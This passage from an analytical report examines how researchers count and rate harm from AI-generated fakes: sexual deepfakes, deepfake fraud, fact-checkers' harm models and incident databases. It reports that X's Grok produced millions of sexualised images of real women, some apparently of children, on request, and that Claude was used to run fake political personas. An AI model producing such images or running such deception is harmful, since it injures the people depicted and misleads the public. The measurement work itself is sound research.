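Both studies probably undercount deception. Wired could collect only uses that somebody had noticed, which excludes any fake that fooled everyone. People who make deceptive fakes have little reason to agree to an interview, and those who do agree have good reason to describe their work as harmless. But journalists are more likely to write about a sinister fake than about a candidate's AI-made greeting, which would make deception look more common than it is. The figure of one half therefore describes only Wired's collection. Daepp and colleagues also point out that trackers disagree about what a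 deepfake is, and that some count consensual and even beneficial uses, so the deceptive share depends on the definition.

A creator's intent is also a poor predictor of a video's effect. The Carney video alarmed people despite its AI label, while the Connolly video was made to deceive but may not have stopped anyone from voting. Neither review measured what viewers believed or did. Kapoor and Narayanan's count helps correct the impression that AI in politics is mostly fraud, but it can't show how much harm the deceptive half did.

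## Records of victims and losses

Victims of fraud and sexual images can often describe what happened to them, whereas election results don't show which voters a fake swayed. Banks record how much money left an account, and researchers can survey people about whether anyone has made sexual images of them and what followed.

### Two cases of sexual images

In January 2024, X users spread sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift. One post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours, according to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. Jamaica Observer's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) gives 47 million views for a single image, and NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives 27 million in 19 hours. The reports may describe different posts or times, and all three figures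 exclude copies on other accounts.

Three months earlier, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey had discovered that boys in their class were passing around fake nude pictures of them. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes a lawsuit by one girl's family, which alleges that a male pupil copied photos from classmates' social media accounts, made explicit images with an AI app and shared them in a Snapchat group. Nobody has published how many people saw the pictures. Even if 1,000 people did, the Swift post had 45,000 times that many views.

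That ratio does not measure who suffered more. Most people who viewed the images of Swift were strangers to her, whereas the Westfield girls had to sit in class with people who had seen theirs. According to Fox News' *New Jersey student reportedly subject of AI-generated nude photos speaks out*, one of the girls, Francesca Mani, then 14, never saw the images but felt betrayed because a classmate was responsible. She also told Singer that the school summoned the girls by reading their names over the intercom, which would have identified the victims to other pupils in a way that even a perfect log of who opened the images would not record.

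The number of people depicted is more useful than the number of views, but it can be hard to establish even in one school. *Officials* (Yané, 2023) reported seven identified victims and Mani's estimate that there might be more than 30. *Call for action at Westfield High School* (Johnson, 2023) reported at least 30 victims and said the images were on a website. The principal told parents that the school believed all the images were gone, although a school cannot check every phone.

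Private sharing seems to be common. In interviews for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, ten people who had made and shared sexualized deepfakes mostly described sending them by direct message or in private chats to the victim, the victim's friends and family, or their own friends. One considered using pornography sites to ruin a former partner's career but posted the images on WhatsApp instead. Interviews with ten volunteers cannot show how most perpetrators behave, but private sharing leaves no public view count.

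### Surveys of victims

The largest recent survey covers all image-based sexual abuse, which includes taking, making or sharing intimate images without consent and threatening to share them. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, and 22.6% said they had experienced it. Most of these cases probably involved real images. In an earlier survey the paper cites, only 1.2% of adults said someone had made sexual deepfakes of them. According to the research review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, studies often mix deepfakes with other image abuse, which makes it hard to say how common deepfakes are.

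Men and women reported abuse at similar rates in the ten-country survey, but women reported greater harm, so a count of victims understates the difference between the sexes. Reactions also varied in a study cited by Umbach and colleagues, in which 61% of 957 victims described negative feelings, such as shame or fear for their safety, while 39% described neutral or positive ones. Interview studies have recorded post-traumatic stress, isolation and suicidal thoughts among victims. It is less clear whether a fake image does the same damage as a real one. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) note in *There is nothing fake about the harm* that little research has examined whether sexual deepfakes cause distinct harms.

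Official records would miss many victims. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had told nobody, and another 14.3% had told someone but made no report. The 38.8% who did report include people who only used a platform's reporting form, so the share who reported to the police would be smaller.

Estimates of how many American teenagers have been victims of sexual deepfakes differ by a factor of nine. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 in late 2025, and 4% said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them (*Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, 2026). Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) had put the figure at 6%, but the fall may be chance, since 4% of 657 is only about 26 teenagers. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports that 36.3%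 of 557 Americans of the same ages, surveyed in January 2025, said that someone had made a sexual AI image of them without their consent. Among some 20 million Americans of that age, 4% would be about 800,000 victims and 36.3% more than 7 million.

The lower figure is more believable. Steel's researchers sent parents the questions in advance, and only 967 of 9,098 agreed to let their child take part. Those families may differ a great deal from the ones who refused. The researchers excluded 264 of the 936 children who started for giving an age outside the range, which suggests that some of the panel's records were wrong or that some people answered carelessly. More than half of the final sample said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves. In Thorn's survey, only 9% of minors had ever shared a nude image of themselves, real or not. Thorn also recruited through parents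 and paid panels, so its sample is far from ideal.

A better sample gives a figure closer to Thorn's. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, worked with the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL on household surveys that covered 91% to 100% of the population in each of 11 countries. At least 1.2 million children aged 12 to 17 in those countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25. UNICEF asked about one year and Thorn about a lifetime, so the problem may be worse in those countries than in the United States. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites higher figures, including a Spanish study in which one in five young people said someone had made AI nudes of them before they turned 18.

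Even a good survey can only count victims who know what happened to them. Thorn asked respondents to answer "to the best of your knowledge". A Westfield girl who answered in the summer of 2023, when a boy was allegedly copying her photos, would have said no. Fear and embarrassment would also lower the count.

Surprisingly, 5% of boys but only 2% of girls in Thorn's survey reported being victims. That is roughly 16 boys and 7 girls, so the gap could be due to chance. But in surveys of adults, men have also reported fake sexual images of themselves at least as often as women have, even though most of the people in the fakes that researchers find online are women.

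### Counting the images Grok made

Researchers can also count the images, as they did when Grok, X's AI assistant, produced many sexual pictures in late 2025 and early 2026. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok's public account to undress women in photographs or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly on X.

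*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a New York Times estimate that at least 41% of the images Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. According to an analytics company's data, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in that period, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

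The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the totals that CCDH calculated from these counts, which imply about 4.62 million images in all:

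12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Because the random sample is so large, chance could shift the first total by only about 30,000 either way. The second total is based on 101 images, so chance gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. That range does not account for errors the AI tool may have made in judging age.

The definition of a sexualized image affects the estimate far more than chance does. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing and did not look at the prompts. Its 3 million therefore includes images of invented people and of users who asked for a picture of themselves in a bikini. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million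 as non-consensual. Many surely were, but CCDH did not measure how many.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a study by the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and made no estimate beyond them. In a later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined users' requests in public conversations with Grok, collected from 19 February to 27 March, after X had restricted the feature. They counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied.

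| Source | What it examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, from 29 December to about 9 January | Sexual poses, sexual fluids or revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations, 19 February–27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok met | 3% |

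The drop to 3% does not show that X's restrictions cut abuse by 95%, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and had no data from before the restrictions. They also could not retrieve the images in another 1,436 conversations, and X may have deleted some of these images because they were abusive. If all 1,436 conversations had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%.

The study's method gives better evidence on consent than CCDH's, though not proof. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Leaving those out lowers the confirmed share from 3.05% to 2.94%. Repeat requesters, 170 in all, accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases, and nine people accounted for a fifth.

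None of these studies counts victims. The Grok totals count images, and one woman may appear in one or in hundreds. Conger and colleagues note that the forum MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person, but no similar ratio exists for Grok's 3 million images. In the later sample, 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. About 23% seemed to be private individuals rather than celebrities or content creators, although the model's labels for public role were right only 52% of the time.

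The totals also leave out copies that users downloaded and sent elsewhere, and images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, which the restrictions on X did not cover. They don't show what happened to the women. A count of output is useful for judging a company because it shows how much its product made and whether restrictions worked. To measure harm, researchers would have to identify the people in a sample of the images and ask them what happened, which would require great care.

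### Fraud without an audience

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the fakes were meant to deceive only this employee, who then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

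The case also provides unusually good evidence that the synthetic media helped the fraud succeed. According to the police, the employee suspected a scam after receiving a message about a secret transaction, but the call removed that doubt. In the Fideuram fraud, it is harder to tell what the cloned voice added to the text message.

Some frauds use fakes that no person watches. Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) lists 25 incidents in which criminals used AI-generated faces to pass automated identity checks, with losses of $276 million. Another 25 incidents began with a video call, as the Arup fraud did, and cost $363 million, twice the losses from the 93 incidents that began with a phone call.

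Official statistics cover far more fraud but do little to isolate synthetic media. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, sorted by type of scam, such as investment fraud, rather than by whether the criminals used a deepfake. Surfshark's American total, $705 million over almost seven years, is about 4% of the FBI's 2024 figure. Deepfakes may play a small part in fraud, or a large part that nobody records. Someone who loses money to a caller often cannot tell whether the voice was synthetic.

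### Two totals that disagree

Resemble AI puts documented losses from deepfake fraud at $1.28 billion for 2025, while Surfshark puts them at $3.91 billion for January 2020 to September 2026. Surfshark's total for 2025 alone is $2.52 billion, so the other years account for $1.39 billion of the $2.63 billion gap.

The remaining $1.24 billion is harder to explain. Surfshark attributes $1.26 billion to the last quarter of 2025, which leaves the same amount for the first nine months. Resemble AI's figure for the whole year is therefore about the same as Surfshark's for January to September. Surfshark published eight months after Resemble AI, so its total may include late-2025 frauds that came to light in the meantime. It may also include cases that Resemble AI missed or valued differently. Settling this would require comparing the two lists case by case.

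Surfshark built its list partly from Resemble AI's, so their totals are not independent. It also used records from the OECD and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. All three sources depend heavily on news reports. If Resemble AI recorded a loss wrongly, Surfshark could have copied the mistake, so agreement between the totals would be weak evidence that they are accurate.

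Surfshark has also revised its own figures. Its *Facebook led in deepfake-related fraud in 2025* (2026), published in January and compiled without the OECD's records, put losses at $1.1 billion for the first nine months of 2025, compared with $1.26 billion now. Its figure for 2024 fell from $360 million to $335 million. The breakdown by platform changed much more. In January Surfshark attributed $366 million of losses in those nine months to WhatsApp and Telegram, but in November it attributed $84 million to all messaging apps over nearly seven years. It now assigns each fraud to the place where the victim first encountered the scam, which is often a social media advertisement that leads to a private chat.

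Resemble AI's figures don't add up either. The company reports $1.34 billion in consumer fraud and $74.9 million in corporate fraud, which come to about $1.41 billion, or $135 million more than its stated total. It does not explain the difference in its public summary.

Most incidents add nothing to these totals. Resemble AI says that more than 80% of deepfake incidents had no disclosed financial damage and infers that the true toll is far greater. But that percentage includes political fakes and sexual images, for which nobody would expect a financial loss. Among frauds alone, 83% of the 289 consumer cases and 71% of the 41 corporate cases had no reported loss. The whole total therefore comes from about 60 cases, and one $700 million case accounts for half of it. The 240 consumer frauds without a figure might add $12 million if each cost $50,000, or $6.5 billion if their average loss matched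 that of the other consumer frauds, which the $700 million case inflates. Some may have cost nothing because the target recognized the fraud.

A few very large cases also seem to shape Surfshark's loss totals by country. Indonesia and Malaysia each had at most 62 recorded deepfake incidents of all kinds but lost $615 million and $513 million, respectively. The United States had 787 recorded incidents and lost $705 million.

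Both companies also appear to count the whole loss in a fraud as a deepfake loss. Investment scams make up $1.75 billion of Surfshark's total. In these scams, a fake celebrity endorsement draws people into a sales process that ends with them transferring money (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Some victims would probably have invested after seeing an ordinary fraudulent advertisement. Atherton, who writes for the AI Incident Database, also describes most of the deepfakes as "purported" or "alleged", so some of the scams may not have involved AI.

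### Units that fit the harm

| Harm | Main unit | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | People depicted | Effects on each person, and whether viewers know them |
| Sexual images that stay online | Time until removal | Share still online after a fixed period, and later reappearances |
| Blackmail with a fake | People threatened | What the blackmailer demanded, and whether the victim complied |
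| Fraud | Money lost, before and after recovery | Number of victims, and what the loss meant to them |

The money lost is one way to compare frauds, but equal losses do not always cause equal harm. Arup said its $25 million loss did not affect its financial stability. A Florida couple in Atherton's list reportedly lost $45,000 to a fake Elon Musk, which may have hurt them far more. Harm also depends on how many people share a loss. In a Swedish investment scam, 5,000 people reportedly lost 500 million kronor, an average of 100,000 each. The list counts this as one incident, as it does the loss of about $1,080 by the owner of an Indian play school.

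In Thorn's 2025 survey, 4% of minors said someone had threatened to show a sexual image of them, real or fake. The demands were most often for more sexual pictures. Only 16% of these victims reported a demand for money, so a record of financial losses would miss most of them.

The time until a post is removed can understate how long its images stay online. The Swift post stayed up for about 17 hours, but the images were still on other accounts afterwards. CCDH found that 29% of the Grok images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January, and that images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. An average removal time leaves out every image that is still online, so the share remaining after a set period, such as 48 hours, is a better measure. The measured time also depends on when counting starts. Fontana and colleagues cite an experiment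 in which researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity and none were removed within three weeks, while copyright complaints about similar images led to prompt removal.

A platform that keeps a digital fingerprint of each removed image could also count how often people upload it again. Reach matters most for this measure because every viewer could repost the image. Suppose that one stranger in 10,000 does so. A post seen by 45 million different people would lead to about 4,500 new copies, while one seen by 200 would have about a 2% chance of producing any. If those 200 were classmates of the person pictured, they may have more reason to keep the image. If one in 100 of them reposted it, the chance of at least one new copy would be about 87%.

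Reach can also hurt victims directly. Steel cites research in which victims of sexual AI images described being afraid in public of who might have seen the images. A wider audience gives them more reason for that fear, though a victim who doesn't know how far an image spread may be just as afraid.

For advertised frauds, reach can help predict losses. In Surfshark's data, victims first encountered 57% of the frauds on social media. If the Swedish advertisements had reached 2 million people, one in 400 of them would have lost money. An investigator could use that rate to estimate, before any victims came forward, how many people a similar campaign would defraud.

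## Rating how harmful a fake is by judgement

Bank records and victim surveys cover only some kinds of fake, and they arrive late. Before anyone can know what harm a new video will do, a fact-checker has to decide whether to work on it, so fact-checkers and researchers often rate harm by judgement.

### The questions in the harm model

Cunliffe-Jones's model for fact-checkers grew out of a study of 250 false or misleading claims, which compared those that led to harm with similar ones that did not. It asks three questions in order:

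1. Would the claim, if people believed it, give them a substantively false understanding of the facts? A news report that names the wrong type of plane in an air crash would not, but a report that a healthy person has died would.
2. Do enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm if they act on it?
3. Do the believers have the capacity and the motive to act, either now or later if they keep hearing the claim?

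If a claim is only narrowly inaccurate, the assessment ends at the first question and the claim counts as having no potential for specific harm. According to Cunliffe-Jones, the model also requires evidence that similar claims have caused the same kind of harm before.

A recent fake shows how much judgement raters need to answer the questions. It is a clip of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who died in 1975, lecturing on totalitarianism. Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026) reports that the clip is an AI rendition that paraphrases her published work. Anyone it fooled would still learn roughly what Arendt thought, so a rater might stop at the first question. Another rater might object that viewers would wrongly believe they had seen a historical recording.

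The other, described in Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026), is a clip in which a woman seems to demand an end to Sunday-morning church bells because they disturb Muslims. Viewers who believe the clip would hold a substantively false belief, that a real person made this demand. The other two questions are harder to answer. A single angry viewer who believes the clip could attack someone, whereas a lasting change in attitudes to Muslims would take many such viewers and probably many such videos.

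### The 112 items seen in Britain

Full Fact's 2026 study with the University of Westminster, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, applied the model to 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in the UK had seen between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 of the items (83.9%) substantively false and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They concluded that 46 items (41.1%) had contributed to a specific harm or had a substantive potential to cause one, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

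Since narrowly inaccurate items stop at the first question, all 46 should come from the 94 false ones. About half of the false items therefore had little or no potential for specific harm. The researchers grouped the possible harms into eight fields:

- serious social unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse serious enough to affect people's health or behaviour
- financial losses from scams and hoaxes
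- damage to individual or public health
- changes in how the public deals with the police and the justice system
- attitudes to climate issues that affect public policy
- susceptibility to conspiracy theories that could cause harm
- social and political attitudes that influence events

The first four fields cover injuries in the ordinary sense. The last four mostly cover changes in attitude or behaviour, which would meet Cunliffe-Jones's definition of harm only if they had further effects.

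The researchers also sorted the possible outcomes by who could suffer them. One could affect a specific person, eight could affect individuals from no particular group, ten could affect members of a particular community, and 39 could affect much or all of society. The 46 items had 58 outcomes in total, so some items had more than one. Two thirds of the outcomes were in the broadest category, which is also the hardest to verify.

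Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Multiplying that by the share of the 112 items that could do specific harm suggests that about 10% of its checks concern AI content of that kind. But this assumes that the 112 items are typical of the AI content Full Fact checks, and the researchers call them a snapshot. The items also include false statements by chatbots, which are not synthetic media. The figure of a quarter describes the charity's workload, so it could rise because AI fakes had become more common or because staff had taken more interest in them.

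### The Breakout Scale

An *influence operation* is an effort to sway public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed rating such operations by how far their content spreads beyond where it was first posted.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
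| Two | It spreads between communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | A pro-China network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | It spreads between communities on several platforms | "Pizzagate" before the mainstream media reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | A false Iranian story about the Qatar World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
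| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures amplify it | The Democratic Party emails that Russia hacked in 2016, once WikiLeaks became involved |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | The same leak, once the party's chair had resigned |

Nimmo designed the scale for researchers who are watching an operation in progress and cannot measure changes in opinion. They often don't know what the operators want, either. For example, in 2016 Russian trolls organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. The trolls may have been pleased with the turnout or disappointed by the lack of violence. But researchers can observe content moving from one community to another, and it has to reach a community before it can change anyone's mind there.

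The scale therefore measures spread, and Nimmo presents it as an approximation of potential impact. A politician might repeat an operation's message in a debate, and everyone else might reject it. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* separates the effort behind a campaign from people's exposure to it and its effect on them. In those terms, Categories One to Five describe exposure. Category Six covers both effects, such as a resignation, and content, such as a call for violence, whether or not anyone obeys it.

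The scale ranks several incidents from earlier sections in an order that bears little relation to harm. The fake nude pictures of the Westfield girls, which a boy allegedly shared in one Snapchat group, would be Category One, as would the call that cost Fideuram €95 million if the scale covered phone calls. The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly would reach at least Category Four because newspapers reported it, although nobody has identified a voter who stayed at home because of it. A stricter rater might place it lower, arguing that the newspapers were exposing the fake rather than passing on its message.

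Nimmo didn't design the scale for bank fraud or school bullying, but it also has trouble with some political operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works only for operations that need to go viral. The paper quotes the AI company Anthropic, which in April 2025 described a commercial service that used its model Claude to run fake personas promoting clients' political views. Operations that work by building relationships and joining communities could succeed without leaving Category One, and Anthropic called for new ways to assess them.

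### Severity scores from a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates harm described in news reports, rather than harm that might follow. It uses incidents from the AI Incident Database, about half of which now involve video, voice and image generators, according to MIT. A language-model pipeline run by the company Arcola AI uses the reports on each incident to classify it by risk, cause and type of harm. It then scores severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. It also rates the quality of the information in the reports.

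The scale adapts a taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and adds numerical criteria. The taxonomy separates harm that has happened from harm that may happen. Only 214 incidents in the database had CSET classifications by September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Automation allowed the tracker to cover 1,600 incidents, the figure given in MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

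MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the scores. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated them separately, using the same instructions as the language model and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus rating, against which MIT compared eight models. It measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*:

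κ = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between two raters' scores, and E is the average expected from pairing their scores at random. Scores of 2 and 3 add 1 to the total, while scores of 1 and 4 add 9. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

The two reviewers' κ for severity was 0.31, which MIT calls "Fair". This means their squared disagreement was 69% of what randomly pairing their scores would produce. Their agreement may be a little better than this suggests. If most incidents involve only one or two of the ten types of harm, most scores are low, and random pairing would also produce little disagreement. A few disagreements between the reviewers would then be enough to make κ low.

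Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. However, the reviewers' agreement was low, and the comparison favours the models because the consensus came from the reviewers' own ratings. Either reviewer would probably have agreed with the consensus more closely than with the other reviewer. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, one of the models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity, was also the least consistent. When MIT ran it three times on the same incidents, its self-consistency averaged 69% across all the classifications, compared with 94% for Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6.

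MIT acknowledges that ten incidents and two reviewers are a small sample and plans a larger study. It warns that language models sometimes invent details and tend to bunch their scores in a narrow part of the scale. On the tracker's website, MIT adds that the underlying reports are voluntary and vary in quality, and that readers should treat any patterns as indicative.

A larger test could show whether the model rates reports as experts do, but not whether the reports are complete. Most of the frauds that Resemble AI counted had no reported loss. A person or model with only the news story must guess the loss or score it as low. The scores are also ranks rather than quantities. Five incidents with a severity of 1 do not add up to one catastrophe, so an average score for a year would have no clear meaning.

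### How far the ratings can be trusted

The Full Fact study's figure of 46 includes both items that had already contributed to harm and items that might do so, so it is not a count of harmful incidents. Separate figures would be more useful and are feasible because the *Database guide* for the original 250 claims has separate entries for observed and potential effects.

Ratings of potential harm are also difficult to prove wrong. If a fact-checker predicts that a video will start a riot this week and no riot follows, that is some evidence against the rating. But the model also counts harm that a claim might contribute to in future if people keep repeating it. If a fact-checker predicts that a video could help to shift British attitudes to climate policy, there is no date by which the prediction can be judged wrong. Cunliffe-Jones wants independent researchers to compare the model's predictions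 with real outcomes. They would also have to follow up claims rated harmless, to find any harm the model had missed.

The model is also based on 250 claims that circulated in Africa, and it was complete before most of the British items appeared. The mechanisms may well carry over, since a false cure can hurt people anywhere, but a riot in Britain might depend on different conditions from those behind the African cases.

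Raters may also disagree when they apply the harm model. In *Database for Fake News*, Cunliffe-Jones (2024) accepts sole responsibility for any inconsistency in the original judgements. Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact tried the model on 100 false claims in 2024. According to CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the trial and concluded that it was a challenge to apply the model consistently across people and organisations. If a second team changed the verdict on ten of the 112 British items, all in the same direction, the share with potential for harm would fall to 32% or rise to 50%.

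Selection could distort the share far more. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 AI fakes could do specific harm, and researchers pick half of those but only 4% of the other 950. Their sample would contain 25 potentially harmful fakes and 38 others, so they would report a share of 40% when the true figure was 5%. Fact-checkers look for claims that matter, so the real share among all AI fakes is probably well below 41%, though nobody knows by how much. The sample would also miss harmful fakes that circulate privately.

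### Deciding what to check first

Despite these problems, the ratings can still help set priorities, which is the main purpose of the harm model. Fact-checkers in the 2024 trial used a seven-question version for a provisional assessment before they chose a claim to check, and a 14-question version for a fuller assessment after the check. The Wisconsin researchers found that the short version helped users notice harmful scenarios they had missed at first and quickly drop less important claims. Fact-checkers may still choose a harmless claim for other reasons, such as teaching readers how to spot a fake.

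The Breakout Scale can help in deciding when to respond to a fake. Nimmo argues that a prompt response matters most at Category Three, because stories that spread on several platforms tend to attract journalists soon afterwards. A researcher could use the MIT scores to choose the few dozen reports most worth reading in full.

Harm ratings can help fact-checkers choose which fakes to check even if most of the fakes rated dangerous are harmless. Suppose that 100 new fakes appear in a week, that five of them will hurt someone, and that a team has time to check 40. If it chooses at random, it will catch two of the five on average. If it checks the 40 that its raters consider dangerous, and these include four of the five, it will catch twice as many. But the other 36 would have hurt nobody, so a newspaper that reported 40 harmful fakes that week would overstate the true number, five, by a factor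 of eight.

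## What incident databases capture and miss

MIT's severity scores and Surfshark's loss totals both draw on public databases of AI incidents, so they leave out any case not recorded there. Of the three databases that matter most for synthetic media, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor cover all kinds of AI harm, while the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database covers only political deepfakes.

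### How each database works

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and most reports are news articles. Editors review them and group those about the same event under one title. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions and listed 1,460 incidents. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, so a credible accusation is enough. A basic entry describes the event, names the people harmed and the system's alleged developer and deployer, and links to the articles.

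The OECD's monitor takes groups of articles about the same AI-related event from a news service and uses language models to classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Each entry has an AI-written summary, an AI-written explanation of the classification, and labels for the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the AI system's task.

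Researchers at Purdue University built the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, explain that they start from news reports about prominent fakes, follow the links to other articles and posts, and code each item by hand. They also include "cheapfakes", made with simpler editing tools. The database has fields for views, likes, comments and shares, the sharer's follower count, any label or watermark, and whether the sharer presented the item as real.

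| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Political Deepfakes Incidents Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes an entry | Contributors and editors | Language models | Researchers |
| What an entry describes | A harmful event, or sometimes a cluster of them | An event, a circumstance or a series of events | One fake image or video |
| Harm needed for entry | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm, or a plausible route to it for a hazard | None |
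| Fields on spread | None | None | Views, likes, comments, shares |
| Fields on harm | Parties harmed | Types of harm, groups affected | Types of harm that news reports link to the fake |

The political database is the most useful of the three for studying reach because it has engagement fields. But if the figures describe one main post, they leave out copies on other accounts and platforms. The database's first phase also omitted audio and concentrated on the United States, so the Slovak recording of 2023 was a poor fit.

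### One fake under three sets of rules

Walker and colleagues use the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon as an example of financial harm, because share prices dipped. Their coders record the type of harm that news reports link to a fake and cite the evidence, but they don't record how large the harm was. A 0.3% fall in share prices that lasted minutes would get the same mark as a fraud that emptied someone's savings account.

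The picture would qualify as an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition because newspapers alleged that it had moved the market. The entry could name investors as the harmed party, but the developer and deployer would probably be listed as "unknown". It would link to the news coverage but give no figure for how many people saw the posts.

The OECD's software would classify the picture as an incident where a group of articles reported that it caused the market's fall, and as a hazard where the articles covered the harm such pictures might do. The number of entries would depend on timing, because the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues warn that it may treat related articles published further apart as separate events, so an analysis published two weeks after the hoax could become a second incident.

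### When a general article becomes an incident

Some OECD entries do not describe a particular event. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* summarises an article reporting that the volume of deepfakes rose by nearly 900%. The monitor explains that it classed this as an incident because the article discusses AI systems that had already caused harm, such as financial scams, and realised harm takes precedence over warnings about the future. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", so the classification is defensible. But a count of entries gives this article, which covers a year of deepfakes worldwide, the same weight as one fake video in one town. If some of the scams behind the article have their own entries, the count includes them twice.

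The OECD's *AI Deepfake and Generative Content Cause Widespread Harm* combines fake product reviews, deepfake abuse of women and fraud against businesses in one incident. The explanation for classifying it as an incident mentions only deceptive advertising and fake reviews. A researcher who searched for harm to women would still find it because "women" is among its labels, but would not learn who made the deepfakes or how many women they depicted.

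Mengesha and colleagues measured how much such entries can distort a count of American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of raw entries grew almost tenfold, but a rise from one case to three is too small to establish a trend. The distortion could be similar for deepfakes, which also attract many general articles. Journalists write more of these when a subject is in fashion, so the count can rise with media interest alone.

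Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined and tried to clean up records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, another hand-curated database. They used language models to discard OECD entries that did not report actual harm caused at least partly by AI, then to group records of the same incident, comparing those up to 45 days apart. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

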